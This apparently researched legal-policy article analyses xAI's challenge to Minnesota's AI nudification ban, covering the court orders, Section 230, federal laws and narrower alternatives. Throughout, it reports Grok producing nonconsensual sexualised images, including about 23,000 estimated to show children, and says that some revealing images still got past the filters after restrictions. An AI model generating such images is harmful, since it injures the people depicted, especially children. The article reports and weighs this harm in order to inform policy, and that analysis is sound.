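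The First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff gave this as the first reason xAI has strong arguments. In an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), he said that a company could be liable even if it wanted to take steps against this use of its technology. In an article for the legal publication Lawfare on 4 November, he wrote that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind an AI company needs before a state can hold it liable. Such a ruling could matter well beyond nudification, since states could otherwise use strict liability against many other kinds of AI output.

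The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responded by accusing xAI of acting like an "ostrich" about the predictable results of its own technology. If that is true, xAI would also be liable under a law that required knowledge or recklessness, so the accusation doesn't explain why Minnesota needed a law that requires neither. The office made its argument under what it called the "forgiving framework of intermediate scrutiny". It did not separately defend strict liability when it argued that the ban would also pass strict scrutiny.

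### Section 230 and the Justice Department

Technology companies often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. Section 230 has not been part of the main argument over HF 1606. In its August brief, the state responds only to First Amendment claims.

X Corp., which runs Musk's social network, invoked Section 230 in a separate lawsuit against Minnesota's election-deepfake law. Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that the company lacked standing to bring that claim before the state had enforced the law, FindLaw reported. The company's First Amendment claim survived but was on hold.

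Section 230 would probably be less useful for Grok than for X. A social network can argue that its users provided the pictures they posted, but Grok's model generates the altered body itself, so a court might well decide that xAI helped create the content and can't claim the protection.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the Grok case, which allows it to give the court its views without joining the lawsuit. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) presented the filing as support for the company. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal restrictions and warned that differing state rules could hold back the AI industry. But Gizmodo pointed out that the department did not explicitly ask the judge to grant an injunction.

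The department's concerns are mainly about policy. States may usually go further than federal law unless Congress has barred it. A state law does not violate free speech just because complying with different state laws is inconvenient.

### How the state could still win

Minnesota's most promising strategy is to defeat the facial challenge. To do so, it would have to persuade the court that most of the images the law would stop are fake nude or sexual images of people who did not consent to them. Research findings on Grok make that plausible, although the researchers did not count the lawful images. If the state succeeded, it would keep its law for now, but a satirist or a consenting adult could later bring a narrower case and would have a good chance of winning.

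The state could also win if judges accepted that the ban regulates a product, or that xAI can't assert its users' rights. Either ruling would end this lawsuit without deciding whether the law is too broad. The first would also let states control what people make with AI by regulating the software. Judges may hesitate to rule that way here, because the product's legality depends on what its pictures show.

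A narrower interpretation would also help the law's defense. The Minnesota Supreme Court could remove many of xAI's best examples by reading the law to exclude men's chests and absurd scenes, or even to excuse companies with good filters. But a court would struggle to add an exception for consent, because the statute never mentions it.

Without one of these, the state would have to defend the law as written under strict scrutiny. It would need evidence that an exception for consenting adults, or a requirement to prove knowledge or carelessness, would let through substantially more abusive images. That could be true, since users might lie about consent and companies might avoid learning what their tools produce. The state asserts in its brief that only a ban on the technology will work, but it offers no evidence comparing the ban with either narrower rule.

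## What the courts decided

No court has decided whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. In September, Judge Donovan Frank let Minnesota enforce the ban because he thought xAI had sued too late and had not shown that it faced urgent harm. In October, the Eighth Circuit blocked enforcement during the appeal without explaining why.

### How to read the orders

To block the ban while its lawsuit continues, xAI must persuade the court on each of the usual factors: likely success, irreparable harm, the balance of harms and the public interest. Because xAI is challenging a law passed by a legislature, it must show that it will probably win, not just that it has a fair chance.

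Irreparable harm is serious, imminent harm that a later award of money could not repair. Losing the ability to speak often qualifies, though lost revenue usually does not. In 1976, a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury.

The Eighth Circuit has recently been stricter about proof of irreparable harm. In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 case in which a trial judge found that the plaintiffs would probably win a First Amendment claim and presumed that they met the other factors for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit reversed because the plaintiffs had to prove irreparable harm separately, and it expressed no view on their free-speech claim. A judge can therefore refuse an injunction without considering whether the law is constitutional, as Frank did.

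| Ruling | Likely success | Irreparable harm | Balance and public interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 31 July | Not discussed | Delay suggested that none was immediate | Not discussed | Refused |
| Frank, 4 September | Not discussed | Not shown | Strongly favoured the state | Refused |
| Frank, by 9 September | Not decided | Not shown | Earlier ruling stood | Refused |
| Eighth Circuit, 2 October | No reasons | No reasons | No reasons | Granted |

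### Frank's three refusals

Frank's two-page July ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), rests only on xAI's delay. The company had asked for emergency protection nearly three months after Governor Walz signed the law and three days before it took effect. Frank wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked the two sides to agree on a way to keep things as they were until he could hear the motion on a normal schedule, but they could not. He then set a hearing for 19 August and treated the motion as a request for a preliminary injunction.

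Critics of the ban read this order correctly. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* attributed the refusal to the late filing and noted that the refusal did not make the law a good one.

The 14-page September ruling discusses harm in more detail. Frank returned to the delay and wrote that he did not doubt xAI "would have acted more quickly" if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. xAI had also warned of penalties of up to $500,000 per violation and said it could lose money and users by changing Grok. According to eWeek, Frank found that the company had not shown these losses were likely to happen soon. By then xAI had modified Grok for Minnesota users, which made a sudden wave of penalties less likely.

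He then compared xAI's position with the public's and found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). His reasons included the nearly unanimous vote, xAI's concession that the state has an interest in curbing these images, and RAINN's testimony to legislators, which included the estimate of 3 million sexualised Grok images. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Frank as writing that about 23,000 of them "were of children". The researchers had estimated only that those images appeared to show children. The difference probably did not affect the result, since xAI was not disputing the state's interest.

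In another passage, Frank weighed the harms on each side. He called the ban "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology and noted the state's view that acting after an image circulates is not enough. This resembles the state's argument that the law is narrowly tailored, but it is not a ruling on free speech. Frank did not test whether a law with an exception for consent would work as well.

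Judge Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would examine them fully as the case proceeded, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success. At the end of the ruling, he wrote that he might later consider a permanent injunction "on the merits", which he would have had no reason to leave open if he had upheld the law.

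Because Frank skipped the free-speech question, the public interest was harder to judge. The public has little interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law, however good its purpose. If the ban is constitutional, xAI's users lose nothing they had a right to. Frank could reasonably give weight to a democratic vote in the meantime, but his conclusion that the balance was so one-sided depends partly on the question he had put off.

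xAI next asked Frank to suspend the law during its appeal. A company must ordinarily make that request to the trial judge before it goes to the appeals court. Miller reported on 9 September that he had refused, again because xAI had waited too long and had not shown enough irreparable harm.

### The deepfake ruling and the problem of delay

Frank's approach had recent support from the Eighth Circuit. On 9 February 2026, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, three of its judges refused to block Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes, largely because one of the challengers had waited 16 months.

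That challenger was Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video of Vice President Kamala Harris saying things she had never said. He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying it was a parody, and Franson shared Musk's post. She and Kohls then sued over the deepfake law.

Franson argued that she had not really delayed, because the legislature had amended the law in July 2024. The judges replied that the amendments changed only the law's timing and penalties, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. Franson had voted for the original law, so she knew what it prohibited. Her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" that normally accompanies such a request, a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The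 judges did not decide whether the law was constitutional and said Franson could still seek a permanent injunction. *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case page by the legal nonprofit HLLI, lists a 9 March petition for the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case.

xAI waited 81 days after the governor signed HF 1606, about a sixth as long as Franson. It also sued before its law took effect, whereas Franson had been subject to hers for more than a year. The February ruling is therefore an imperfect precedent for refusing xAI an injunction. The Eighth Circuit held only that the trial judge had acted within his or her discretion in counting Franson's delay against her. It did not hold that every judge must do the same, and certainly not after less than three months.

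The state had a closer comparison in Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That ban was also due to take effect on 1 August. Challengers filed three lawsuits against it, the first a week before the governor signed it and the last eight days after. This left enough time for full argument, and the court ruled on 27 July, the day xAI filed its complaint. The Attorney General's Office accused xAI of "manufacturing an unnecessary emergency".

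xAI's delay is a convincing reason for refusing an order overnight, as Frank did in July. It is a weaker reason for refusing a preliminary injunction in September, after both sides had filed their arguments and appeared at a hearing. The delay still suggested that xAI was not very worried, but it no longer forced the court to rule in a hurry. In its appeal, xAI disputed that it had delayed at all, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

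#### What the ruling says about parody

The Eighth Circuit also held that Kohls had no standing, meaning that the law did not injure him in a way that entitled him to sue. The election law covers only videos "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them, and Kohls labeled his as parody. HF 1606 uses very similar wording, so the ruling somewhat supports the state's claim that the nudification ban exempts parody.

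But Franson did have standing, because she had shared the same video without a label and a reasonable person might have believed it. Standing depended on the label rather than on whether the video was satire, so a lifelike satirical image that Grok produces without a label could be closer to Franson's post than to Kohls's.

### The October order

*xAI Continuing To Try To Block Minnesota’s New AI “Nudification” Law* (Carmenaty, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was asking the Eighth Circuit for the protection Frank had refused. Minnesota urged the judges not to grant it. They granted it on 2 October in a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relayed a CBS Minnesota report.

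The order favors xAI. Under Eighth Circuit precedent, judges normally block a law only if they think the challenger faces irreparable harm, so the judges who issued this order were probably less troubled by the delay than Frank was. They probably also thought xAI had a real chance of winning its appeal.

The judges' view of the ban itself is harder to infer because they didn't explain their order. They may have found the First Amendment argument strong, or they may have wanted to prevent possible harm while they studied a difficult case. The appeal is about whether Frank was wrong to refuse a preliminary injunction, and xAI could persuade the judges that he misjudged the harm without getting a final ruling on free speech. A different set of judges may decide the appeal.

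The order may also apply only to xAI. Reuters reported that the order put the law on hold, but xAI's original motion asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Companies that run other image generators or "nudification" websites therefore can't safely assume that the order covers them.

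Ellison is also the only defendant, so an injunction against him may not prevent a person in a nudified picture from using the statute to sue the company that made the picture.

#### Where the appeal stands

The Eighth Circuit had not ruled on the appeal by early December 2026, and the October injunction remained in place. The judges could agree with Frank about the delay and let Minnesota enforce the ban again. If they found that he was wrong about the harm, they could tell him to consider xAI's likelihood of success or consider it themselves. Only the last option would produce much guidance on the First Amendment, and it would still be a prediction about the outcome rather than a final judgment. When the challengers' lawyer asked for such guidance in the deepfake case, the Eighth Circuit replied that it "does not sit to dispense guidance" it doesn't need to give.

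The state's motion to dismiss the lawsuit, filed on 19 August, is also on hold. A week later the two sides jointly asked Frank to postpone it, and he agreed on 1 September, according to AI Challenge Watch.

### What changed for Grok's users in Minnesota

Minnesota could enforce the ban from 1 August to 2 October. xAI said it had disabled Grok's nudification capability for users in the state and added Minnesota-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine. According to eWeek, xAI also reported that moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10%.

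These changes support the defenders' claim that a company can respond to the law without shutting down, since xAI adjusted one product in one state and kept operating there. The Attorney General's Office argued in court that xAI's financial losses must be minor if it could alter the tool to avoid liability. But the changes do not show that Grok complied fully, since that depends on how many unlawful images still got through.

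They also give the critics' fears some support. xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people, and the company told the appeals court that Grok had "rigorous protections" against it. If those protections worked, much of what xAI began blocking in Minnesota was probably material it would otherwise have allowed, such as a swimsuit edit of the user's own photo.

The extra moderation may instead have caught abusive requests that Grok's filters had previously missed, in which case xAI could have blocked them before the law required it to. The increase of at least 10% in moderated requests is consistent with both explanations, because xAI did not report how many of the additional requests were for satire, consensual pictures or abuse.

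The figure also comes from xAI, which was trying to show the court how much the law burdened it. The company could make the evidence more useful by publishing a sample of the blocked requests, with users' names and photographs removed, and comparing it with requests from a neighbouring state such as Wisconsin, where the ban did not apply.

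## Would a narrower law protect children as well?

A narrower law could probably protect children almost as well as HF 1606, but existing laws elsewhere do not. Most of them punish the person who makes or shares an image, and they rarely cover images edited to show a child in a bikini. Texas and California also regulate the companies, but their laws include conditions about knowledge and consent that Minnesota left out. Those conditions would address many of the critics' objections, though each would let some abusive images through.

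### What CSAM law covers

Federal law defines child pornography as a picture of a minor engaged in "sexually explicit conduct", which includes sex acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, anus or pubic area. The definition also covers pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in such conduct, so a fake nude of a classmate can qualify. Minnesota's criminal law has a similar provision.

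These laws punish people who knowingly produce, share or possess the material. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the federal court about a school district employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to make sexual abuse images of them. The Justice Department prosecuted him. Prosecutors can therefore use existing law against a user once the police have identified him.

A picture of a child in an ordinary bikini usually falls outside laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Courts consider the child's pose and whether the picture focuses on the genital area. They have sometimes found pictures of clothed children lascivious, but swimwear alone is not enough. Straight Arrow News' *New Minnesota law will ban AI-generated nude deepfakes* reports that in January, Grok generated a post saying its own picture of two girls in "sexualized attire" had "potentially" violated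 CSAM laws. The post has no legal authority, but "potentially" was about right. HF 1606 very probably covers such pictures, so it protects children in a way that CSAM law does not.

The company whose tool made the image is also rarely liable under CSAM law. The main offences require knowledge, and an image generator can produce a picture without any employee seeing it. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but not to look for it.

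Victims are testing whether xAI is liable under other laws. In a class action filed on 23 January, plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to install safeguards against nonconsensual deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). If such claims succeed, Minnesota will have less need for a special statute.

### The Take It Down and DEFIANCE Acts

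The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a real person without consent, including a realistic AI fake. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. The act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not swimwear, and it does not penalise someone who makes an image and keeps it.

Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. That duty took effect on 19 May 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026).

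A legal duty to remove images could lead platforms to remove more of them. Indicator described a University of Michigan audit in which researchers reported AI-made nudes to X. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations but none of those reported as deepfake nudes.

But the 48 hours begin only when someone requests removal. RAINN told Minnesota legislators about a woman who did not know for more than seven months that a man had posted fake nudes of her. By then, the images had hundreds of thousands of views. Children also share these pictures in direct messages, where a removal request may not help. A blackmailer may never publish the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation found a guide for offenders that recommended using nudification tools to blackmail children.

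The removal rule also threatens speech, because a platform facing a deadline may delete lawful pictures to be safe. Masnick called the federal bill "a censorship machine" before it passed.

The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly produces or distributes sexually explicit deepfakes of them, solicits and receives such deepfakes, or possesses them with intent to distribute, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). Victims could recover up to $250,000 and would have ten years to sue.

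The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok. Six months later the House had not voted, as Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reported. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The act would help a victim who knows who made the picture and can afford to sue. It would do little for the many victims who cannot identify the maker, and it would not make platforms liable for the deepfakes that people share on them.

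### How Texas and California differ

Minnesota objects that the alternatives to its ban act too late. This is largely true of the federal laws but less true of the Texas and California laws, which also regulate the businesses that make the images.

| | Minnesota | Texas (SB 441) | California (AB 621) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Services** | Any that can nudify without the user's skill | Dedicated nudification apps, and sites that recklessly help make images for payment | Dedicated deepfake pornography services, and those who knowingly or recklessly help |
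| **Images** | Any intimate part, including the inner thigh | Naked intimate parts or sexual conduct | Nudity or sexual conduct |
| **Adult's consent** | Makes no difference | Prevents liability | Prevents liability |
| **Company's knowledge** | Not required | Knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent | Presumed for dedicated services |

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* defines a nudification app as one "primarily designed and marketed" for making intimate images. California's test is a service's primary purpose, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Either definition easily covers an app advertised with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN quoted to Minnesota legislators.

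Neither fits Grok, which people use for many other things. Indicator also reported that users had made nudes with an app that offered AI videos of people hugging Jesus. A law limited to dedicated apps would give other developers a reason to present their products as having an innocent purpose.

Texas law has another provision that could cover a general service. It makes the owner of a website or app liable for recklessly helping to produce intimate images "in exchange for payment" if the owner also knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent. X limited Grok's image creation to paying users in January, so a Texas victim could argue that this provision applies. A court would have to decide whether an ordinary subscription counts as payment for the image.

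California makes dedicated services keep evidence of consent. The law presumes that an adult did not consent unless the creator or distributor can produce that person's express written consent, according to the Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621 strengthening protections against deepfake pornography*. For a minor, consent is irrelevant. Minnesota could use the same presumption for general image editors. This would address the state's concern that users lie about consent, because a company could not rely on a user's word.

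Texas's law is harsher on users than Minnesota's, which penalises only the service. In Texas, someone who knowingly makes a lifelike nude of another person without a signed agreement commits a crime, even if they keep the picture private or label it as fake. A satirist might therefore prefer Minnesota's law.

### Can a company simply turn nudification off?

Sen. Erin Maye Quade said her bill only required companies to turn off their nudification functions. In RAINN's press release, she called stopping companies from allowing nudification "the only way to protect Minnesotans". If companies could comply just by turning these functions off, they would have little need for a good-faith defence.

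Dedicated nudification apps are the simple case, because their product is undressing people in images. They are also a large part of the problem. RAINN told legislators that more than 24 million people had used them in a single month, and that 16 nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

A general image editor usually has no separate nudification function to turn off. The same model that changes a coat into a jacket can also change it into a bikini. Its owner can stop it from editing any photographs of real people, which is fairly reliable but also prevents harmless edits. Otherwise, the owner can filter users' requests and the finished pictures.

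Filters miss some abusive requests and block some lawful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them abusive, and its filter blocks 95% of the abusive requests and 2% of the lawful ones. It would stop 950 abusive edits and miss 50, while refusing 1,980 lawful ones. About two-thirds of the refused edits would be lawful, even though the filter handled about 98% of all requests correctly.

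In January, xAI announced restrictions meant to stop Grok's account on X from editing real people into bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. The company also said it would block such edits in places where they were illegal, Levy and Ortutay reported. Grok still made some revealing pictures afterwards.

That record supports Maye Quade in one important respect. Grok's output changed quickly once xAI acted, so the company had far more control than it had been using. But the pictures that Grok still made show that a company can restrict a feature without disabling it completely.

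xAI's admission that it can disable the feature does not settle the matter, because some images may still get through and HF 1606 has no separate rule for them. A judge could only impose a smaller penalty.

Developers who publish an image model for anyone to download can build in safeguards before release, but they cannot update every copy afterwards.

### Five possible changes

#### Cover minors only

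This change would free the most speech, including satire about politicians and every edit that adults request to images of themselves. It would also exclude adult victims such as Molly Kelley.

Some children would lose protection too, because a service could mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. It could reduce that risk by refusing to nudify anyone who looks younger than 25, but it would then also refuse pictures of some young adults. Asking for the user's age would not help, because the user is often not the person in the picture.

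#### Exempt consenting adults

An exemption for consent would allow swimsuit selfies, previews of breast reconstruction and nude images that a couple had agreed to make. It would reduce protection for children very little as long as the service had to establish that the person depicted was an adult. The main risk would be to adults whose consent someone had faked.

A checkbox marked "I have permission" would be almost useless. For a selfie, the service could compare the upload with a live picture from the user's camera. For a photo of anyone else, it would need to contact that person directly and check their identity and age.

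Texas already has a rule of this kind. *H.B. No. 581* requires companies that offer tools for making certain sexual images to ensure the person depicted is an adult and has consented to the use of their face and body. But it exempts any company that prohibits such images and takes technical steps to limit them.

Real checks could be demanding. A federal bill on intimate images, for example, would require written consent from the people depicted, on an official form covering their identity, their age and the specific acts shown, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Protect Act US S 5129*. These records would protect people from impostors but would be very damaging if they leaked. Many general services would probably refuse all nude edits rather than keep such records, so the exemption might allow less speech in practice than its wording suggests.

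#### Exempt satire and news

This exemption would remove the doubt about lifelike political pictures, such as a shirtless governor. A news exemption would add less, because journalists can report on nudification without making new examples.

An exemption for satire would leave politicians and other public figures, especially women, less protected, because harassers could call a degrading picture satire. Children would lose little protection if the exemption covered only pictures of adults.

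The service would have trouble applying the exemption without the context that makes a picture satire. A rule about what the picture shows would be easier to follow. For adults, Minnesota could limit "intimate part" to roughly the body parts in its law on sharing private sexual images, which would allow pictures of shirtless politicians and most swimsuit pictures. It could keep the present definition for children, so that the law still covered a girl edited into a bikini. But women edited into bikinis against their will would lose protection.

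#### Require knowledge

With a knowledge requirement, the law would still ban companies from knowingly providing the same kinds of pictures. Companies would worry less about penalties for accidents, so they would be less likely to block harmless edits.

A narrower law's effect on victims depends on what the company has to know. If it must know about a particular image, it could escape liability for most of what its software makes automatically, and it would have a reason not to look. The law would work better if a company could be held liable when it knew that its tool regularly produced such images, or when it ignored obvious signs that it did. The evidence would come from complaints, internal messages and test results.

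Even then, the first victims would have no claim. Before xAI had that knowledge, Grok would have produced about 2,100 sexualised images a day that appeared to show children, based on the average rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

#### Protect services that take reasonable safeguards

A safeguards defence would also encourage companies to allow more lawful edits and reward them for preventing abuse before anyone complained. But it would leave people unprotected if their pictures got past a reasonable filter.

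SB 441 offers a model for a narrower law, though its defence for AI developers applies only to the criminal offence and not to victims' lawsuits. To qualify, a developer must prohibit the images in its terms and take "affirmative steps" to prevent them, such as filtering pictures before users see them or providing effective reporting tools. The statute sets no minimum success rate. In early January, when Grok was making sexualised images in enormous numbers, xAI could have cited its rules and whatever filters it had to claim such a defence.

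Minnesota would need a stricter version. The law could make the company prove that independent testers had recently checked its safeguards, that the safeguards blocked a high share of abusive requests, and that the company fixed known failures by a deadline. The testers would have to take care with images of children, because making CSAM is illegal even for a test. Small developers would find the audits expensive, but less frightening than a possible $500,000 penalty for each mistake.

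### How the options compare

| Option | Lawful images it frees | Who loses protection | What the service must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | None | Nobody whom the ban now covers | Whether the edit adds a realistic intimate part |
| Minors only | All images of adults | Adults, and teenagers who look older | Age |
| Exempt consenting adults | Selfies, medical previews and agreed nudes | Adults whose consent someone fakes | Identity, age and consent |
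| Exempt satire and news | Lifelike political pictures | Public figures, especially women | The picture's purpose |
| Require knowledge | None directly, but fewer accidental blocks | People depicted before the company knows | Complaints and its own records |
| Protect reasonable safeguards | None directly, but fewer accidental blocks | People whose pictures pass a good filter | How well its filters work |

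The present law, as written, gives children the broadest protection. An exemption for adults with proven consent would barely reduce that protection and would address critics' most common objection. A minors-only law would also keep most of the protection for children, but it would leave too many adult victims unprotected.

The choice between strict liability and a safeguards defence is closer. Strict liability pushes a company to stop every image, while a safeguards defence would excuse it for some that get through. Minnesota could partly make up for this by letting victims recover their actual losses in every case and reserving the large state penalties for companies that were reckless or had poor safeguards. xAI might still object to paying damages without fault, but it would no longer face billions of dollars in penalties for honest mistakes.

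A combined law would therefore cover general image editors as well as dedicated apps, keep the broad definition for children, and exempt images of adults who had verifiably consented. It would probably protect children nearly as well as HF 1606 if it set a demanding standard for safeguards.

It is not yet clear how much protection children would lose under a narrower law. Texas's laws had been in force for four months when the Grok surge began and did not prevent it, but that was one state's untested rule against a service operating worldwide. Minnesota's stricter ban was in force for only two months before the Eighth Circuit suspended it. Researchers could learn more by sending the same harmless test requests, using photographs of consenting adults, to image services from states with different laws.
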